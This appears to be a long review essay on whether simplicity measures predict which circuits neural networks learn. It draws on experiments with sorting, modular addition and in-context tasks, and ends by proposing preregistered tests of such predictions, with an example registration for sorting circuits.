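In one of the three tasks, a transformer sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. Training uses a fixed collection of D urns, each with its own mixture of types. The memorizing strategy compares the balls drawn so far with all D urns and predicts from the urns that match best. The generalizing strategy counts the balls of each type, adds one to each count, and predicts each type in proportion to its count. If there are eight types and four of the first ten balls are red, it gives the next ball a 5/18, or 28%, chance of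 being red.

Memorizing gives better predictions for the training urns, but counting also works for new ones. Memorizing requires storing every urn, so its complexity grows with D, the number of training urns. Counting takes the same few lines of code however many urns there are, so adding urns widens the gap in complexity.

Earlier experiments had found that transformers trained on many tasks tend to generalize, but that some of them later return to memorizing. To explain both results, Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the log-odds in favour of memorizing are

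γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) × ln 2.

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing strategy's average loss is on the training urns. K_M and K_G are the complexities of memorizing and generalizing. The first term is the evidence for memorizing, which grows with training, and the second is the penalty for its extra complexity. A logistic function turns the log-odds into a weight between 0 and 1, and the predicted output is the weighted average of the two strategies' predictions.

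Suppose the evidence term is 10 and the complexity term is 14. The log-odds are −4, so memorizing gets a weight of about 2%. When the evidence term reaches 18, the log-odds are +4 and the weight is 98%. If α is 0.5, evidence grows with the square root of N, so raising the evidence term from 10 to 18 takes 3.24 times as many training steps.

To estimate the two complexities, the researchers wrote each strategy as a Python program, added any data it needs, such as the table of urns, and compressed the result with four standard compressors, keeping the smallest size. They then fitted the three remaining numbers, α, β and γ, to the transformer's predictions. For each task, they fitted on 80% of the combinations of N and D and held back the other 20%.

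Across 72 sets of results with different network widths, input lengths and task sizes, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' outputs in a regression task. It agreed with them 92% of the time in a classification task, and its rank correlation with them in the urn task was 0.97. Wurgaft and colleagues did not need access to the network's weights.

The complexity measure explains only part of this success. The fitted exponent β cannot change which strategy counts as simpler, since raising two numbers to the same positive power preserves their order, but it strongly affects how much the difference matters. With complexities of 10,000 and 1,000 bits, the gap is 9,000 when β = 1 and only about 68 when β = 0.5. So the researchers fixed the ranking in advance but estimated the strength of the preference from the networks' behaviour. Unlike Marty and colleagues, they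 could not have calculated a switching point before seeing some of the behaviour they wanted to predict.

The 20% of combinations that the researchers held back are also a fairly easy test, because they come from the same grid as the ones used for fitting. A formula that captures the general shape of a smooth map can predict them even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The formula also applies only after an initial period of training. The researchers set the end of that period by a rule of thumb, which they made stricter for regression because the looser version included too much of the early phase.

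Their new predictions are better evidence. The formula implies that the time before a network returns to memorizing should grow more than proportionally with the number of urns. This happened in runs of up to ten million steps, although the last two networks returned more slowly than predicted. The researchers gradually reduced the learning rate in this experiment because they found that this brought the networks closer to the predicted path. That makes the test somewhat less independent, but the fitted maps did not guarantee that the relationship would continue in much longer runs.

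Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a program's compressed length and its difficulty for a transformer is a crucial limitation. Operations that look alike in Python may differ greatly in difficulty for a transformer. The exponent β may absorb part of this mismatch, which would improve the fit but make it harder to tell what compressed length contributes.

### Preferences after training

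Some experiments test whether a trained model favours simple patterns in its input. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, used Markov chains, random sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. It depends on the last symbol in an order-1 chain and on the last three in an order-3 chain. With three possible symbols, an order-1 chain needs a table of next-symbol probabilities with 3 rows, and an order-3 chain needs 27.

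This design gives an unusually secure complexity ranking because the simpler class lies inside the more complex one. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which only the last of the three preceding symbols affects the next. Deora and colleagues trained transformers on both kinds of chain and then gave them new sequences. On order-1 sequences, the transformers' predictions matched counts based on the last symbol, although counts based on the last three would eventually have worked too. On order-3 sequences, they matched counts based on the last three symbols.

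But the transformers had seen both kinds during training, and using the smallest adequate table is the best way to predict sequences from such a mixture. A table with 27 rows spreads the same observations over more rows, so its estimates are noisier. The preference could therefore come entirely from learning to predict well. This preference shows that the trained model favours simple hypotheses about its input, which is different from training favouring a simple circuit. A model could need a complicated circuit to decide which table to use.

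Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested Chronos, a family of pretrained models that forecast series such as electricity demand. For a straight line or a single wave, they wrote a simple continuation that carried on in the same way and a complex one that added more waves. They measured the difference in complexity as the number of bits needed to specify the added waves. With 16 possible frequencies, 8 heights and 8 starting points, for example, each wave takes 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 bits. The simple continuation wins if the model gives it a higher probability than the complex one.

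The largest Chronos model favoured the simple continuation more consistently than the smaller ones did. When the gap in complexity is zero, the two continuations are identical, so the win rate has to be about 50%. At very large gaps, Yu and colleagues made the added waves stronger and removed any hint of them from the earlier part of the series, so that every model would approach 100%. They also reduced the noise as the gap grew. Because of these other changes, the rise in the win rate is weak evidence about the effect of the gap in bits. Comparing models at the same gap is more informative.

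Even in that comparison, a larger model may favour the simple continuation because it follows the pattern already visible in the series and so forecasts better, rather than because it is simple. A fairer test would pair a simple and a complex continuation that the earlier data supported equally well.

Model size also seems to have opposite effects in two of these studies. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider transformers memorized more, which their formula expresses as a weaker complexity penalty, while larger Chronos models showed a stronger preference for simplicity. The results don't contradict each other, because the first concerns which strategy a network learns in training and the second concerns how a trained model rates two forecasts. But they make it risky to claim that larger models have a stronger simplicity bias without saying which kind.

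### From features and strategies to circuits

All these experiments identify the winner mainly from behaviour. Shuffling the colour of a digit shows whether a network uses colour, but not what it computes from it. Wurgaft and colleagues say they deliberately do not explain how the transformer carries out either strategy. Two networks that both count balls could do so with different circuits.

A model can also contain a circuit for the losing solution that its behaviour doesn't show. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) examines transformers trained to turn statements into questions. Two rules fit the training sentences. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. They differ on "the dogs that do wait don't move", which the first rule turns into "do the dogs that wait don't move?" and the second into "don't the dogs that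 do wait move?"

Partway through training, one network followed the main-clause rule on 30% of the test sentences that separate the two rules. The researchers then searched for subnetworks, sets of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that would follow one rule with the other heads switched off. They found one that followed the main-clause rule 100% of the time and another that did the same for the first-auxiliary rule. Both kinds of subnetwork remained detectable for most of training, even as the whole network moved towards the main-clause rule.

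Training appears to have built both solutions, and the network's behaviour appears to have reflected their relative influence. The search used some test sentences to find these subnetworks, so it could have created them, but the same search failed in untrained networks. It also failed to find a first-auxiliary subnetwork in networks whose training data contained sentences that ruled it out, even after the researchers tried 128 search settings. When a network contains both solutions, a correct prediction of its behaviour does not mean that training selected one circuit and discarded the other.

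The method of Marty and colleagues is also hard to transfer to circuits. They could measure the complexity of colour and shape separately because shuffling the digits' colours leaves their shapes intact, and vice versa. The Clock and the Pizza use the same two numbers and produce the same sums, so shuffling the data can't isolate either circuit. Researchers could restrict the architecture to make one circuit impossible, much as Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in some of their networks, but they would then be measuring complexity for a different learner.

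The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues also does not carry over directly to modular addition. The lookup table and the rotations both fit the training pairs, so once a network can do either, ΔL is close to zero and only the complexity term is left. As a compressed program, the rotations are far shorter than a table of 3,830 answers. The formula would therefore favour the rotations from the start, but the networks of Nanda and colleagues memorized first. Wurgaft and colleagues do not claim that their formula covers this case. Their transformers train on newly drawn sequences at every step, while the modular addition networks train on the same pairs thousands of times. A formula can therefore predict strategies almost perfectly in one kind of training and give the wrong order in another.

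In at least one solvable case, the winner can be predicted from the model's depth and its training data, without ranking the algorithms by complexity. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained transformers to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve this exactly if no two connected points are more than 3^L steps apart (nine steps for two layers). They also proved that training leads to the exact algorithm if most training graphs are within this limit and, if most exceed it, to a rough rule based on how many links each point has. Restricting the training data to graphs within the limit made standard transformers learn the exact algorithm too.

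The link-based rule is presumably simpler, yet it wins only when the training graphs are too large for the exact algorithm. The outcome depends on how well each algorithm fits the training graphs, given the network's depth. A researcher who ranked the algorithms only by simplicity would have predicted the same winner in both conditions.

Testing a simplicity prediction about circuits requires looking inside the network as well as at its answers. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* did this by removing an attention layer to tell the two algorithms apart.

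## What if the winner changes while the complexity ranking does not?

A simplicity explanation is doubtful if researchers can make the losing circuit win without making it any simpler. Gatmiry and colleagues came close to doing this in their sorting experiments by changing only the size of the random starting weights.

### One attention layer or two

To sort a list, a network only has to find the next larger number at each step, and one attention layer is enough for that. The networks Gatmiry and colleagues studied had two attention layers, but some didn't need the second. They call the circuits in those networks "single-stage" and the circuits that need both layers "two-stage".

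The initialization scale is the typical size of the random weights at the start of training. With a scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26% of 100 networks learned the two-stage circuit. Small changes to either layer decided the outcome:

| Initialization scale, layer 1 | Initialization scale, layer 2 | Networks that learned the two-stage circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
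| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |

The single-stage circuit is simpler if we count attention layers. Program length might give the opposite order, because two-stage circuits sort almost every list, and a program that always sorts is shorter than one that must also reproduce the single-stage circuit's particular mistakes. Whichever we use, any measure that scores only the finished circuits ranks them the same way in all three rows, so it must give the wrong winner in either the first row or the last.

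A defender could reply that simplicity is one influence among several and that the starting weights can overpower it. On this view, the 74% of networks that learned the single-stage circuit at equal scales reflect a mild preference for fewer layers. But when Gatmiry and colleagues made the starting weights in both layers very small, the split was roughly even. A real preference for fewer layers should have been clearest there, where the starting weights carried the least information. (The paper is inconsistent on this point, since a figure caption describes single-stage circuits as nearly universal outside a narrow range of scales.)

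Results from deeper networks also count against a preference for fewer layers. None of the 50 four-layer networks with equal scales used only the first attention layer, although one layer would still have been enough. Halving the scale of the other three layers produced 14 networks that used only the first.

Two further experiments are less of a problem for simplicity explanations, because they changed the task or the network, which may have changed the complexity ranking too. Nearly all networks learned the single-stage circuit when the numbers ranged from 1 to 64, but most learned the two-stage circuit when the range extended to 512. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a single attention layer is worse at distinguishing neighbouring numbers when there are more of them.

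Width had the opposite effect. With numbers up to 256, every network that learned the task used the two-stage circuit at a width of 32, and none did at a width of 80. The two circuits were equally common at a width of about 61. The researchers reason that a wider network has more nearly perpendicular directions for representing the numbers. The single-stage circuit can then work with smaller weights, which training reaches more easily when the initial weights are small.

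This is a proper simplicity explanation. It uses weight norm as the measure and gives a reason for the ranking to depend on width. Someone could test it by measuring the norms of both circuits at several widths and checking whether their order reverses near width 61. But it can't explain the table, because the weights a circuit needs don't depend on where training started.

### When the extra layer helps

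Two-stage circuits perform better on lists longer than the 16 numbers used in training, apparently because longer lists have smaller gaps between numbers. If a list contains K different numbers between 1 and N, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (N + 1)/(K + 1). For N = 256, this is about 15 with 16 numbers, 2 with 128, and exactly 1 with all 256. Single-stage circuits fail on lists of consecutive numbers, which are extremely rare in training but have small gaps like those in long lists.

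In many two-stage circuits, the first layer handles small gaps and the second handles large ones. At intermediate gaps, the first layer also seems to give the second an upper limit on where to attend. At average gaps, the second layer attended most to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first.

The pattern reverses when the task is to find the smallest number, apparently because two-stage circuits make mistakes when many numbers are close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. The lists in this task could contain repeats, and single-stage circuits had more trouble with those. If the second-smallest number appears n times, the minimum receives most of the attention only if its attention score is more than log n higher, which is about 2.3 for ten copies.

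A third task, making change by always taking the largest coin that fits, resembled sorting, but the split between circuits was less clear. The number of attention heads also mattered. In one sorting experiment with two heads per layer, every network was single-stage and handled longer lists. So even for sorting, the number of layers a circuit uses doesn't determine whether it generalizes.

### Reasoning or memorizing

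Initialization scale can also determine whether a network combines rules or memorizes cases. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a number followed by two symbols, each standing for an operation. Symbol 3 meant "subtract 2" and symbol 4 meant "subtract 8", so the pair 3, 4 should subtract 10. They deliberately trained the network to subtract 6 for that pair instead. They gave correct answers for 14 other pairs and left the pair 4, 3 out of training.

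A network that learned the separate operations would subtract 10 for the pair 4, 3, while one that ignored the order of the symbols would copy the exception and subtract 6. Small starting weights favoured the first solution and larger ones the second. With still larger weights, deep networks did poorly even on pairs they had seen. The researchers tried nine learning rates for each seed and kept the best accuracy for each solution, so their results are better evidence of what a scale makes possible than of what it usually produces.

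Zhang and colleagues explain the result by complexity. The first solution needs four operations, while the second needs ten mappings, one for each unordered pair. The first also has to store the exception, which makes the comparison five to ten. These counts are the same at every initialization scale. To explain why the winner changes, they add that a network with small weights starts with little capacity and gains only as much as the task requires. They found neurons pointing in a few shared directions in its trained weights, which they take as a sign of low complexity. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports that larger weight decay pushes networks the same way.

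*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) reports that, in a related task, networks generalized worse when their initial weights were too small. Each of eight symbols stood for a fixed reordering of 16 items, and networks had to apply pairs of symbols they had never seen together. At a moderate initialization scale of 1.1, all 12 seeds reached at least 84% accuracy on new pairs. At 0.5, only 8 of 12 exceeded 50%. If small weights simply strengthened a preference for simple solutions, making them even smaller should not have lowered accuracy.

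The timing of weight decay mattered even more. Weight decay throughout the 20,000 training steps gave 91% accuracy on new pairs. Applying the same total amount over 5,000 steps gave up to 93% when those steps were near the middle of training, but only 15% when they were the first 5,000. Starting that early window 100 steps later raised the average to 61%, and starting it 400 steps later raised it to 93%. Each setting had three seeds, so the jump from 15% to 61% could come from two networks switching solutions. Still, neither solution became simpler in those 100 steps. Ali did not find this timing effect in modular addition, where well-tuned constant weight decay worked better.

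### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Even the order of the training examples can change the winner. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow up to 100 shuffles of three or five objects and report the arrangement after each one. The models learned one of two mechanisms:

- **Associative.** The model combines neighbouring shuffles, then combines the results, so each layer can double the number of shuffles it covers. Three layers are enough for eight shuffles.
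- **Parity-associative.** The model first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. It then finds the rest of the answer by a similar process of combination.

Li and colleagues distinguished the mechanisms by replacing internal activations and by training small classifiers to read the arrangement and its parity from each layer. They note that the patterns they found are necessary for these algorithms but don't prove that the models run exactly these steps.

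Some runs that differed only in the order of the data ended with different mechanisms. Across all runs, architecture and starting weights mattered most, and model size had little effect. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they were already trained on ordinary text, and the parity mechanism if they started from random weights. Teaching a model parity beforehand steered it towards the parity mechanism. Teaching it to predict artificial documents with a topic structure always led to the associative mechanism, while documents made of random symbols had no effect.

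One could easily call either mechanism simple after the fact, because the associative one uses a single procedure and the parity one starts with an easy feature. But the order of the training data doesn't change either description.

### The same algorithm in more neurons

The learning rule, which determines how a network turns its errors into weight changes, can alter a circuit without altering its algorithm. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same rotation algorithm, but the number of neurons carrying it out varied. The researchers calculated an effective count of these neurons from the size of each neuron's outgoing weights. If half the neurons had equal outgoing weights and the rest had none, the effective count would be half the layer.

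With Adam, a standard optimizer, about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer took part in the circuit. When the researchers rescaled the gradients so that every neuron had a gradient of the same size, the number rose to 254. Training loss and total weight norm changed by only a few percent, while accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. When they made the same change in a network that had already grokked, its circuit spread over nearly all the neurons within a few hundred passes through the data.

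Sager and colleagues propose that a neuron stays in use only if its learning signal is large compared with the pull of weight decay. This explanation needs no complexity ranking, and it is more specific than saying that training favors circuits with few neurons, as someone who had seen only the 154-neuron circuits might have concluded. They tested it with two experiments, either of which could have refuted it. Adjusting only the pull on each neuron spread the circuit just as widely. Equalizing the learning signals while keeping each neuron's ratio of signal to pull fixed left the circuit concentrated.

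Networks trained with some learning rules never learned the rotations. With feedback alignment, which sends error signals backwards through fixed random weights, networks memorized the training pairs but still failed on new ones after 15,000 passes. Sager and colleagues say this fits the weight-decay account of grokking, because a signal that is not a true gradient can maintain weights that decay would otherwise remove. The result therefore supports weight norm as a measure of complexity, but only when the learning rule lets decay remove those weights.

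Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue more generally that an optimizer biases which solutions a network learns, much as an architecture does. An optimizer may even reverse a simplicity bias. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most of its set-ups, but that an image network trained with Adam learned more complex ones faster.

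### Training away from a short description

Another way to test a complexity measure is to start training from a solution that scores well on it. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, using small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time. Each starting network perfectly predicted strings from an artificial language, such as balanced brackets or a run of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s. Some came from earlier searches, and the researchers built others by hand.

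Each network's score is the number of bits needed to write it down plus the number needed to encode the training data using its predictions. Weights are written as fractions, so 0.1 (1/10) takes fewer bits than the smaller weight 0.02234 (1117/50,000).

An evolutionary search then modified a population that included the perfect network. For the language of *a*s and *b*s, the results were:

| Network | Bits for the network | Bits for the training data | Total |
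|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect network | 139 | 1,532 | 1,671 |
| Search penalizing squared weights | 600 | 1,515 | 2,115 |
| Search minimizing total bits | 139 | 1,529 | 1,668 |

The penalty on squared weights led to a network that saved 17 bits on the training data but took 461 more bits to write down. Its predictions on new strings were 11% worse than the best possible. The search that minimized total bits gave the best predictions on new strings across all six languages. In three of them, it also found networks about half as long as the perfect ones.

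Gradient descent can't minimize this description length directly, because the length jumps when a fraction changes. Abudy and colleagues therefore trained the perfect networks with ordinary penalties or none, and every version drifted from its starting point. For balanced brackets, training with a penalty on squared weights lengthened the description of the weights from 148 bits to 4,874, and the gap from the best possible predictions grew from 0.8% to 4.4%.

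The bit count probably exaggerates how much the circuits changed. If a weight moves from 0.1 to 0.10003, it needs a much longer fraction but has almost the same effect. In the language of *a*s and *b*s, the description became about twenty times as long, while the gap grew only from 0.1% to 0.3%. These experiments show that ordinary training does not minimize this kind of description length, even when it starts from a short solution. They are weaker evidence that training moves to a different algorithm. They also don't count against prequential code length, which uses the learner itself as the code.

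### Whatever reduces the loss soonest

A rival explanation is that a circuit wins if it can grow through a series of gradient descent steps that each reduce the loss, and that training never involves comparing finished solutions. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* defends this view with an argument about circuits that can form in parts.

Suppose one solution has two parts, each needing 10 yes/no settings to be right, and each part lowers the loss by itself. Another needs only 15 settings but doesn't lower the loss until all of them are right. The second is simpler but harder to find. A blind search would need about 2,048 guesses (2 × 2^10) for the first and 32,768 (2^15) for the second. Gradient descent doesn't guess blindly, but it also needs partial progress to lower the loss.

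If this is right, a network should often learn several solutions to the same task when they are about equally hard to learn. The essay tests this with images that contain both a handwritten digit and a pattern, either of which reveals the label. The network learned to use both at similar rates. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, by contrast, networks ignored complex features when a simple one was available. The two results are compatible if the features in the earlier experiments were not equally hard to learn, but that explanation is post hoc.

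The essay also reports a complication from modular addition, where the circuits for different frequencies formed in sequence, but often two or three at a time, which would be unlikely under a purely greedy search.

Sometimes the rival explanation and the simplicity explanation are hard to tell apart. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes a simplified attention model in which one head at a time learns the strongest remaining feature. It calls this a simplicity bias because it treats the strongest feature as the easiest. But "strongest" here means how much the data vary in a certain direction, so the same behaviour could equally illustrate a greedy search.

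Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, give a more exact account of how an early solution can hold back a later one. They study the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. It competes with a memorized list of which words usually go together. Once the network has the list, the average gradient that drives the induction head shrinks to a fraction

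r + (1 − r)v

of its former size, where r is the share of rare words that are not on the list and v is how often a common word has an unusual partner. If r is 10% and v is 20%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The induction head still forms, but later. The formula is exact only in the limit of a strong memorized solution and a large vocabulary, but someone can calculate it from the data before training.

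Musat and colleagues also studied a competition between circuits that hardly differ in simplicity. In a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. All three versions do the same thing with the same number of parts. Which one the network learned depended on its starting weights, and the boundaries between outcomes were very sharp in places.

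Whether a circuit wins can depend on the starting weights of other circuits. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 won when its own weights started large, but the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a large weight that belonged only to the circuit in layers 1 and 2. That circuit in turn seemed to need a large weight from the one in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppresses the one in layers 1 and 3, which leaves room for the one in layers 1 and 2. The training curves appear to support this, but it is an interpretation of results the team already had.

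Explanations based on the path of training can be post hoc too. Whichever circuit wins, someone can say that it must have been the quickest way to reduce the loss. Researchers therefore need to choose a measure of speed in advance, just as they do for simplicity.

The same applies to sorting. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger gradients and so develops first. If the first layer solves the task early, training puts little pressure on the second to become useful. The second layer in single-stage networks almost never attends to the number the network is about to output, which is consistent with this explanation. A stricter test would use networks whose layers start with weights of equal scale, where the outcome is uncertain, and check whether the layer that develops first predicts the final circuit.

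### Can simplicity be relative to the learner?

A defender of simplicity explanations could say that all these cases used the wrong kind of measure. If simplicity is relative to the starting weights and the optimizer, changing either one can change the ranking, and the winner may still be the simplest circuit for that learner. Learner-based measures already risk being circular, and this version can easily become empty, because whichever circuit wins can be counted as the simplest.

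A circuit's complexity could be defined as −log₂ of the share of runs that produce it. With equal scales, the single-stage sorting circuit would score 0.43 bits and the two-stage circuit 1.94, and raising the scale of layer 2 to 0.013 would reduce the two-stage score to zero. Like the same definition based on P(f), this one always ranks the most frequent circuit as the simplest, so no result could contradict it.

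A better candidate is the distance from the starting weights to the circuit, which someone can define without knowing the winner. If a circuit needs the weights w* and training starts from n random weights with an average of zero and a scale of σ, the average squared distance is

‖w*‖² + nσ².

Raising σ in one layer adds the same amount to the distance for both circuits, so it can't change their order if each circuit is treated as a single set of weights. But each circuit has many equivalent copies, for example with its neurons in a different order, and training may move toward the nearest one. Larger starting weights in layer 2 could bring the nearest two-stage copy relatively closer, so distance might still explain the sorting results. If someone calculated the distance to the nearest copy of each circuit and the order reversed at the scales where the winner changed, relative simplicity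 would have predicted the change.

The reply therefore saves the explanation only if researchers can calculate the relative measure without running the competition. Even then, the explanation is much narrower than a general preference for simple circuits. It also isn't clear how much of training the measure must include. A measure based only on the starting weights and the optimizer would miss the order of the data, which mattered in the shuffling models, and the 100-step delay, which mattered in Ali's networks. A measure that included all of this would have to follow training almost step by step, and anyone who could do that could predict the circuit without ranking circuits by complexity.

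A more modest claim would be that relative simplicity predicts how often each circuit appears across seeds and data orders in a given set-up, not which one a particular run will learn. The effect of width on sorting fits this claim, since the share of two-stage networks fell, as expected from weight norm. Such averages are most useful if training gradually loses its dependence on the starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* suggests that the noise and finite step size of ordinary training can erase some of that dependence. In the sorting networks, however, the starting weights still determined the circuit after 60,000 steps.

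## What should a preregistered simplicity prediction contain?

If simplicity predicts only how often each circuit appears in a given set-up, a researcher has to name the set-up, the complexity measure and the expected frequency of each circuit before training the networks. Preregistration lets them prove that they did. They deposit their hypotheses, planned measurements and decision rules with a service that time-stamps them, such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, then run the experiment and report any departures from the plan.

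### Proposals for machine learning

Preregistration is common in medicine and psychology but rare in machine learning. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) proposed it for natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned preregistration, and only two of those shared their own registration.

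Their list of questions covers the hypotheses, what the researchers will vary and measure, the parameter settings, the data, and how the results will test the hypotheses. AsPredicted's form adds three questions that matter for circuits: whether any data exist already, which observations the researchers will exclude, and how many they will collect. Fixing the number in advance prevents researchers from adding runs until they get the result they want. Exploratory work needs no registration, since its purpose is to find hypotheses rather than test them.

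*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how much a late choice of measure can matter. In earlier work on how widely social media posts spread, a model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 re-posts was right almost every time, because few posts get that many. A model that predicted the number of re-posts from the same data accounted for only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first and present it as a success.

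Hofman and colleagues propose a two-part form. Researchers complete the first part before training, stating the question, variables, data, measure of success and baselines. They complete the second after choosing a final model but before opening the test data, recording the model's details and any changes to the first part.

Six PhD students tried the form in 90-minute sessions, using survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice instead of listing options. One wanted to register two versions of the problem. Another registered a method for filling in missing answers and kept to it despite coming to prefer a different one during training. Five of the six saw benefits, and four said the form would discourage people from choosing outcomes or metrics after seeing results. They also worried that the form takes time and reduces creativity, and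 that it is hard to check whether anyone followed a plan.

The researchers asked the students what they would do if test accuracy was disappointing. Half described steps that involved going back to the test data, so some had filled in the form without understanding its purpose. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether registration makes results more reliable.

### Two interpretability studies with rules set beforehand

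In 2026, at least two interpretability papers fixed thresholds or decision rules before their analyses. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained small transformers to track nested brackets and set four tests for a description of how they work:

- **Behaviour.** The description's output probabilities must differ from the network's by less than 0.0001 on a standard measure.
- **Weights.** After alignment, the average squared difference between the weights in the description and in the network must be below 0.001.
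- **Causes.** The predicted and measured effects of altering each component must have a correlation above 0.99.
- **Importance.** The predicted and measured losses after removing each component must also have a correlation above 0.99.

The main network missed the first threshold, with a difference of 0.000174. McCann reported this as a near-miss and did not loosen the threshold.

It passed the other three tests, but only after changes that made failure impossible. The original plan was to estimate each component's effect from gradients, but in three of five networks these estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects. McCann switched to a method whose estimates equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. McCann also replaced a hand-written description with an annotated copy of the trained network, so the difference in weights was zero. McCann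 calls these passes trivial, but also calls a change of regularizer the project's "one deviation" from the plan, even though the paper also describes changes to the estimation method, the description and the sample size.

The tests became informative again when McCann used the description of one network to predict four others trained with different seeds. The predictions clearly failed, with weight differences between 0.26 and 0.30 and correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. These failures led McCann to hypothesize that the networks compute the same function in internal coordinates that are rotated relative to one another. Researchers who plan to compare circuits across seeds therefore need to register how they will align the circuits. A registration should also say what result would make each test fail, because a later change can guarantee a pass even if the threshold stays fixed.

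Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a common way to grade descriptions of a network's features, in which a language model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the description. In one public collection, the passages that should not fit had an average of 3.6 marked words, compared with 1.9 for those that should. A rule that only counted marked words was right 96.9% of the time, while the language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time.

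That rule required knowing how many marks the non-fitting passages had. Chen later found a rule that didn't need this information and scored 90.5%. Because this second rule came from looking at the data, Chen froze it and registered a test on 500 new features, where it scored 90.2% against 84.4% for the language models. A researcher who finds a promising complexity measure after seeing the results could likewise freeze it and register a test on new tasks.

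Chen also registered a test of whether such cues change which features rank highest, with the wording of each verdict fixed in advance. The verdict was "ranking harm not shown". To check how informative this verdict was, Chen planted a cue in half of the features and applied the same rule 200 times. It never returned a verdict of harm. The planted cue had raised the scores without changing their order much, so there was little harm to detect. The test's sensitivity on real data therefore remains unknown. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by checking that a decision rule can return each possible verdict before they register it.

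Neither study addresses why training produced one circuit instead of another. No published study appears to have preregistered a test of a simplicity explanation for a circuit.

### A registration for the sorting circuits

The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues suit such a test because researchers already know two solutions and can tell them apart. The table shows what a registration written before those experiments might have contained.

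| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data already seen | None |
| Claim | Training favours the sorting circuit that needs fewer attention layers |
| Complexity measure | The number of attention layers the trained network can't sort without, calculated by a script deposited with the registration |
| Candidate solutions | Single-stage (score 1) and two-stage (score 2); anything else counts as "other" |
| Task and training | Lists of 16 different numbers from 1 to 128; two layers with one attention head each; 60,000 training steps |
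| Seeds | 100 new seeds for each pair of initialization scales, with no replacements |
| Initialization scales (layer 1, layer 2) | (0.003, 0.003), (0.01, 0.01), (0.03, 0.03), (0.013, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.013) |
| Classification | Switch off the second attention layer. A network is single-stage if it still sorts at least 99.9% of lists perfectly, and two-stage if it sorts at most 1% |
| Threshold | At least 60 of the 100 networks are single-stage at every pair of scales |
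| Failure | Fewer than 60 at any pair; 40 or fewer counts as evidence of the opposite preference if most of the rest are two-stage |
| Other measures to report | Sum of squared weights at equal loss, and compressed program length, whatever they show |

The prediction could pass or fail under this rule. If the two circuits were equally likely, 60 or more networks would be single-stage at a given pair of scales about 3% of the time. If 70% of networks were single-stage at every pair, the prediction would pass at all five pairs about 94% of the time.

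The classification entry should specify a cutoff, a stopping time and a policy for networks that never learn to sort. The 99.9% cutoff comes from Gatmiry and colleagues' work on four-layer networks, where the choice of cutoff hardly affected the number of removable layers. The stopping time also mattered little in their width experiment. Training for 100,000 steps instead of 60,000 moved none of 775 networks from one class to the other, although 16 stopped solving the task.

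Exclusions could matter more. Suppose 55 of 100 networks are single-stage, 25 are two-stage and 20 never learn to sort. The prediction fails if the single-stage share is calculated from all the networks (55%), but passes if it is calculated only from those that learned to sort (69%). Gatmiry and colleagues had a good reason to exclude networks that can't sort from their width experiment, since removing a layer from one reveals nothing. The registration above includes them in the total, which makes the prediction harder to pass. Either policy is defensible if the researcher chooses it beforehand.

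Removing a layer shows whether a network needs it but not what it does. Gatmiry and colleagues also redirected the second layer's attention to a different number, and at large gaps two-stage networks then output that number almost every time. A preregistration could include this test as a second check. It should also allow for differences between networks of the same class, because some two-stage networks needed the second layer even for consecutive numbers, though most did not.

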